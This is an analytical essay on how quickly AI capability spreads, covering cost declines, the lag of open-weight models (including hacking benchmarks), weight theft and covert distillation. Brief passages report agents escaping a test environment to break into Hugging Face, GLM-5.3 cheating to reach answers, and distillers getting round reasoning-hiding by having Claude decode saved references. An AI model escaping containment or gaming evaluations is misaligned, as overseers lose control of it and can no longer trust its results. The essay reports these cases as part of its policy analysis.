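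A sixfold yearly gain is twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty. With a sixfold gain, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today, the most the treaty would allow, would fall below the treaty's monitoring threshold in 2.6 years instead of 4.2. Combined with the 1.49-fold yearly gain from chips, this makes training about nine times cheaper each year, while *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes 3.9 times. At the ninefold rate, a firm with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach a new capability about 2.1 years after the leader, instead of 3.4.

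The rate may be higher still inside the leading companies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Claude models took to train. A LessWrong post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), adds that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. If outsiders' overestimates have grown over time, a method like that of Ho and colleagues would attribute gains from algorithms to computation. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company with few chips might not be able to find the same improvements.

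Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki proposed that companies pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on pretraining loss would not weaken as algorithms improved. But it would not cover what models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning.

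Small developers probably gain less from better algorithms than these averages imply. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this figure by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for the improvements they didn't test, the gain for small training runs was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

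The researchers attributed most of the missing gains to improvements that work better at larger scale. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, they estimated an early transformer's advantage at 352-fold. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning. The study still supports Sanderson and colleagues' view that builders with few chips gain less from methods that depend on scale.

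Small developers may not notice methods whose value becomes obvious only in larger models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious until models grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows that measured progress also depends on the training scale researchers use for the comparison. In an example with invented numbers, the same year's improvements give about a 3-fold gain at the new, larger training scale and a 2.5-fold gain at the old one. The lower figure applies to a small developer whose budget has not grown.

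People who download a finished model still benefit from methods that worked only at large scale, so for most agent builders the price of inference matters more than the price of training.

### How many more actors could pay

Suppose that a task costs $10,000 today. If the price falls k-fold a year, the task will cost 10,000/k^t dollars after t years:

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
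|---|---|---|
| 13-fold, the average for all scores | $769 | $59 |
| 4.6-fold, the open-weight trend | $2,174 | $473 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold | about $270 | about $28 |

As an illustration of how many more actors could pay, let N be the number who can afford a price c, and suppose that the following holds, where a depends on how budgets are distributed:

N ∝ c^(−a)

If a is 1, ten times as many actors can afford $1,000 as can afford $10,000. If a is 0.5, only about three times as many can. When the price falls 13-fold a year, N grows by a factor of 13^(a × t). Starting from 1,000 actors who can afford the task today:

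| Distribution of budgets | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | about 3,600 | 13,000 |
| a = 1 | 13,000 | 169,000 |

The values of a are guesses, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the distribution of budgets matters as much as the speed of the price fall. The number of actors would take twice as long to grow by the same factor with a at 0.5 as with a at 1. If prices fell at the open-weight rate of 4.6-fold a year, the number of actors would grow 4.6-fold in two years with a at 0.5, and 21-fold with a at 1.

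The formula also stops working at low prices, because once a task costs $59, almost anyone in a rich country who wants it can pay. Further price cuts then add few new actors, and skill becomes the more important limit. Lower prices also let the original 1,000 actors make more attempts. A budget of $10,000 that pays for one attempt today would pay for 13 in a year and 169 in two years, so enforcers could face many more attempts even if the number of actors did not change.

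### Why agents may not get cheaper as quickly

The cost of answering test questions is a poor guide to the cost of running an agent that works for hours, tries things that fail and uses far more tokens. The benchmark closest to agent work in *The Price of Progress* is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The price of achieving a given score on it fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate is based on only 13 data points. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of almost 50 percent.

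The newest abilities also stay expensive. The same paper found that the cost of running the best available model on its three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because better models are often larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A builder may therefore pay more for this year's best performance than for last year's, even though the price of matching last year's best has fallen sharply.

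The philosopher Toby Ord thinks high running costs will persist. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time, whereas training costs can be spread over many users. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that the cost of a given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first agent able to do some complex job cost $50,000 to run, a tenfold yearly fall would bring that down to $500 in two years. Ord's point therefore applies mainly to builders at the frontier, and gives little reason to expect existing abilities to stay expensive.

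Epoch AI qualifies its own figure by warning that models below some size may not work well as general agents, however developers train them. It adds that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and break down more easily. Both are reasons to expect the price of reliable agents to fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

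Model calls are also only part of the cost. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, signing as Mira, listed retries, scaffolding, and the person who checks the work before anyone uses it. The cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt takes $10 of model use and $20 of a person's time, and half of all attempts succeed, each finished task costs $60. If model use becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the cost falls only to about $42. A criminal who sends thousands of fraudulent messages may not need to check each one, so the remaining costs could hold back honest firms more than some attackers.

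To measure how agent costs are changing, researchers would need a fixed set of long tasks with results that a computer can check, kept private so that developers can't train on them. Every quarter, they would find the cheapest combination of model and scaffold that finishes, say, 80 percent of the tasks. They would count the cost of failed attempts, tools, rented computers and human help as well as tokens, and report open-weight models separately. *The Price of Progress* already asks evaluators to publish the price of their tests and the resources they use. With a few years of such data, enforcers could replace the 13-fold figure with one that applies to the agents they have to deal with.

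## How soon capable models reach people outside the leading companies

People whom every provider refuses to serve get little benefit from low prices, because they have to wait for an open-weight model that can do what closed models already do. This lag was three to seven months in measurements from 2026, depending on the task and the method. Leaks and theft can shorten it.

### Measuring the lag

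On a chart of test scores over time, the best closed models form one rising line and the best open-weight models form a lower one. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months. If a company released a much stronger closed model tomorrow, the gap would widen at once, but the lag would grow by only a day each day until an open model caught up. Defenders can use the gap to judge how much stronger their best model is and the lag to judge how long they have to prepare.

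Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind at the time was not clearly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the scores from many random samples of its data and treats the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, which rises to six if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher.

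Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the choice of rule can affect the result. It came out in April 2026 with an estimated 151.6 points, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, but under the lenient rule it might have, since their margins of error overlap. It was also 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later.

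Other researchers compare release dates, which tends to give a shorter lag than a daily average. Suppose a new open model comes out every three months, and each is three months behind at release. The lag then grows to six months before the next model arrives, so the daily average is four and a half months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a scale borrowed from school exams. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

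p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI's charts adjust this scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing a task would have a 91 percent chance if it scored 400 points higher.

### The lag in general ability

From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In early 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points. The 90 percent confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so the increase may not be real.

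CAISI's results suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which had been released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

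The most recently measured lags are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A firm that used Ergo instead of Kimi because it would not run a Chinese model would be almost three months further behind.

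### The lag in hacking ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested models' hacking skills in more detail, using 70 narrow tasks such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best hacking models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

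The open models were further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

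AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. The second explanation would matter more for general agents.

The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months the institute had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought unusually large advances in April 2026, and the institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match those advances.

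Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete run shows only that a model can attack small, badly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

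Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer. ExploitBench tests this with 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

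### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Less than a month later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, another open model, which did much better. It came two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments.

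Z.ai did not train a new model from scratch. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, it took GLM-5.2 and trained it further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, many of them built by AI agents. The company wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them rose more than Z.ai had intended. These are the ExploitBench scores from Z.ai's own tests, which give partial credit for unfinished exploits:

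| Model | Weights | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 |

The British and American institutes measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent and Kimi K3 at 32 percent, so Z.ai's figures look credible. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to the best closed model of April but more than 20 points behind the best of August.

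Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), and Vonk (2026) reports the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 had scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

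Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But other testers also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment from 17 September in which CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

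On this evidence, open models took four to five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, counting from its announcement in April to the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The two-week delay, about a tenth of that time, gave Z.ai's partners a chance to look for flaws but left others hardly any time to install fixes.

Epoch AI's estimate for hacking agrees with the previous estimate better than its longer lag suggests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as the level of "6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October rather than from the model's release. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic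 announced Mythos Preview.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Few people could run GLM-5.3 at home. It has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 377 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. The best consumer graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B would need about 16 gigabytes at the same compression, so it would fit on one of those cards.

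Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to reach a given level. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that they match the frontier "within a year or less". If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. This date is a rough guess because the estimate is based on general performance, not hacking.

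The extra months matter for enforcement because hosting companies can't watch for a dangerous model once people can run it on their own gaming computers.

### Leaks, theft and insiders

Some model weights have spread without the developer's permission. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared with early users. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. In both cases, people outside the company already had copies. The developers of the strongest closed models keep the weights on computers that they or their cloud providers control, so these leaks are weak evidence of how easily someone could steal those models' weights.

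Thieves have also obtained other secrets from leading companies. According to *The New York Times*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read staff discussions about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Stolen designs and methods can shorten the lag too, but only for someone with the chips and staff to use them.

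The most thorough public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and breaking into buildings, and defines five levels of security. A company at the third level should be able to stop criminal gangs and many insiders. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority, and Nevo and colleagues thought reaching it would take much more investment over several years. They recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them.

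The size of the files also helps defenders. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in about 100 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it would take almost nine days, which would give security staff more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of a security standard aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders, and a traffic limit cannot stop someone from carrying the files out on a hard drive.

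A leak gives everyone the model at once, while a state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself. The theft would then add one very capable builder and might leave the public lag unchanged. Neither event would affect the averages until someone published the model.

Insiders can use a model before its release, and they need not work for the developer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing, and their staff used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each additional partner gives defenders more of a head start but also adds people the developer has to trust. Companies also have to guard against their own agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models.

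### Why the measured lag may be wrong

Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their best models. If a company finishes a model three months before outsiders can test it, a measured lag of four months is actually seven months.

Open models may also be less capable than their public test scores suggest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 at 60.7 percent, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, the public science exam, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, but scores above 90 percent also leave little room to distinguish a better model.

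Cheating also makes some scores too high. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Evaluators who check only the final answer would count these as successes.

Other errors make open models look further behind than they are in practice. AISI did not tune its software for each open model and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The official tests also run closed models with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. A criminal would get the public version of a closed model, which may refuse to help, but could remove the safeguards from an open one. An open model several months behind could therefore be more useful to them. Refusals can also hinder defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because, Axios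 reported, American models had declined to help.

### Whether developers are closing their models

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own interface. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 155.1 points. If Meta had published its weights, the gap between the best open model and GPT-5.5 Pro that month would have been about 4 points instead of 8.

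The Chinese company Alibaba has also kept some models closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026. This made little difference to outsiders. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than a model Alibaba had published two months earlier, and a week after Qwen 3.6 Plus came out, Z.ai published a slightly better model.

The lag depends on the strongest developer still willing to publish its models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below Claude Opus 5. If either developer had kept its model closed, the lag on that index would have been the same. The lag would grow much longer only if several developers stopped publishing at about the same time. The Trump administration appeared in August to be considering rules for open models, but American rules would not bind companies in China.

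### What would show that the lag is shrinking

AISI provides the best evidence that the lag is shrinking, because it used similar tests in both periods, but its newer result is based on only two open models. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag grew slightly, and Raschka's figure of 93 days comes from a method different from both. Putting these figures in date order would suggest a trend that may not exist.

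The best closed models have also improved since most of these measurements. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If open models take longer to reach that score than they took to match Mythos Preview, the short lag of mid-2026 may have been temporary.

The private set of long tasks that would track the cost of agents could also measure the lag, if every leading model had the same budget for each attempt. For each level of success, researchers would record when the first closed model, the first open model, and the first model small enough to run on one graphics card reached it. They would also need companies to disclose when they finished their closed models. If the lag were shrinking, the gaps between these dates would get shorter from one level to the next.

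The Last Ones already provides one such level. By August 2026, the best closed models could finish it in at least six of ten attempts. If no open model reaches that rate before February 2027, the lag for that ability will be at least six months, close to the top of AISI's 2026 range.

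## Training small agentic models on the outputs of large ones

A developer that is months behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is about companies secretly distilling competitors' models.

### What the student learns from

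A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose that after the words "The doctor opened the", the teacher gives "door" 60 percent, "file" 30 percent and "window" 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 30 and 30 percent. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces this loss, summed over the vocabulary at each position in the text:

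L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. In the example, the loss is 0.13, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. Developers often flatten both sets first, so that the student also learns from the tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

A simpler method uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on the pairs (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*). If the teacher writes "door", the loss is −ln q(door), or 0.92 in the example. The student never learns that "file" was the teacher's second choice, so it generally needs more examples.

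A developer can train a small agent (the student) on records of a larger model (the teacher) doing whole tasks. Each record contains the teacher's reasoning, its commands or tool calls, and the results. Developers usually compute the loss only on what the teacher wrote, because the student doesn't need to predict what a search engine will return. *AgentDistill* (2025) describes one variant that separates each record into segments of reasoning and action, and another that includes retrieved evidence and the output of the agent's code.

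An outsider with only paid access usually can't train a student to match the teacher's full probabilities, because providers of closed models return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. But the outsider can train the student on the teacher's written answers and on most of its record as an agent. Customers typically run the agent's tools on their own computers, so they see every action and result, and the provider can hide only the reasoning in between. An outsider can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher can use all of these methods.

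### From copying style to copying ability

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In one experiment, they trained a single speech-recognition model to match the averaged output of ten models. The distilled model classified 60.8 percent of short sound segments correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for a single model with ordinary training and 61.1 percent for the ten models together.

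In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed that outsiders could cheaply imitate a commercial chatbot. They trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, people liked Alpaca's answers about as much as the OpenAI model's.

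In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained a range of models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often preferred these models at first, because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models hardly improved unless the tasks resembled their training examples.

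DeepSeek changed many people's minds in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller students. It had fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 contained step-by-step reasoning. These are the scores it published, in percent:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
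|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself (671 billion) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading chatbot model of the previous year, scored 9.3 percent on the same mathematics test, well below even the smallest student. The students had learned more than style. Unlike Alpaca, they were trained on long worked solutions, from which DeepSeek had removed reasoning that led to wrong answers, and they started from better base models. The students did less well on tasks that need broad knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing scores 25 percent, the 7-billion-parameter model beat guessing by only about half as much as R1 did.

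DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter base model, without using a larger model's outputs. That model scored 47.0 percent in mathematics, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled one. This single comparison suggests that a small developer gains more from training on a strong model's outputs than from repeating the training that produced it, though a longer reinforcement learning run might have done better.

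This kind of training can work with few examples. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the AIME test rose from 27 to 57 percent, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, too few to need declaring even under the strict draft treaty to halt stronger AI. Results like this depend on a base model that has already learned most of the mathematics, so they don't mean that 1,000 examples can teach an entirely new subject.

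### Students that act

Mathematical reasoning takes place entirely in text, but an agent has to choose tools and react to what they return. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) tested student models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger agent's records of searching for information and running code. They could match or beat models of the next size up that were trained only on written reasoning, especially on unfamiliar types of tasks. Looking up facts and running calculations made up for some of what a small model can't hold in its weights. This training does not directly improve the student's core reasoning, according to the paper.

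Software engineering is a harder test, because one repair can take dozens of steps. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs. The trained model solved 40.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, then the highest score for an open-weight model, but it was more likely than Claude to get stuck repeating the same kind of action.

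*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports results from Anthropic's own experiments. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, while those that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent on the same benchmark.

Training by imitation typically leaves students unprepared for their own mistakes. The records show only what the teacher did in situations the teacher reached, so a student that makes a mistake the teacher never made, such as deleting the wrong file, is in a situation its training did not cover. *MENTOR* (2025) addresses this by letting students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters attempt the tasks themselves, with a reward that draws on how a 235-billion-parameter teacher used the tools. These students outperformed those that only imitated the teacher, including on tools and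 tasks outside their training, but still performed worse than the teacher.

A developer can also skip the training. In *AgentDistill*, a large agent writes reusable tools that a small agent then calls. These tools are similar to the instruction files that experts refined with Claude for scientific computing, and the method requires no chips beyond those that run the small model.

For most hobbyists and small firms, distillation is mainly a way to turn a large open-weight model into a small, cheap one that does a few jobs well. The small model may still be a poor general agent.

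### The allegations of covert distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) notes, but it is illegal to open accounts with stolen credit cards.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had hidden where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, The News reported. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within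 a day. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account.

The campaigns Anthropic described that September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
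| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba used software that prompted Claude to write out its reasoning between special tags before each answer, and Anthropic believes the results helped train three generations of Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company.

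Some of this activity was not distillation in the narrow sense, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and much of Zhipu's traffic was for cleaning data it had already collected. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders have not checked them. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

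Z.ai faces two separate allegations about its GLM models. Shortly after GLM-5.2's release in June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The claim remains unproven, and similar test scores can't establish it because two developers may reach the same level independently. Anthropic recorded Z.ai extracting Opus 4.8's reasoning in June, which makes the claim more plausible, but Z.ai may have collected that data too late for GLM-5.2 or used it elsewhere.

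Anthropic makes a more specific allegation about GLM-5.3, the model that came close to Mythos Preview at hacking. It says Z.ai's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges and collected solutions from another American company's model. According to Anthropic, they had first tried its Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. If this is right, part of GLM-5.3's unusually fast improvement came from a closed model with weaker safeguards than Fable's.

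### What governments did

In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and others of running distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, he warned in a memo that foreign companies could sell products that match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

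On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers.

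The advisory gives the companies' account official support, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but not during the period the advisory gives.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not address the allegations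 of stolen cards and false identities.

### How well the defences work

Checking and banning accounts has had limited success on its own. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Companies that buy saved transcripts don't need accounts at all. Distillers' requests can also look ordinary when viewed individually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that every common method of extracting reasoning also has harmless uses.

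Providers therefore hide their models' full reasoning. Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Distillers have found ways around this. For example, Claude's interface returned a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, but Moonshot saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

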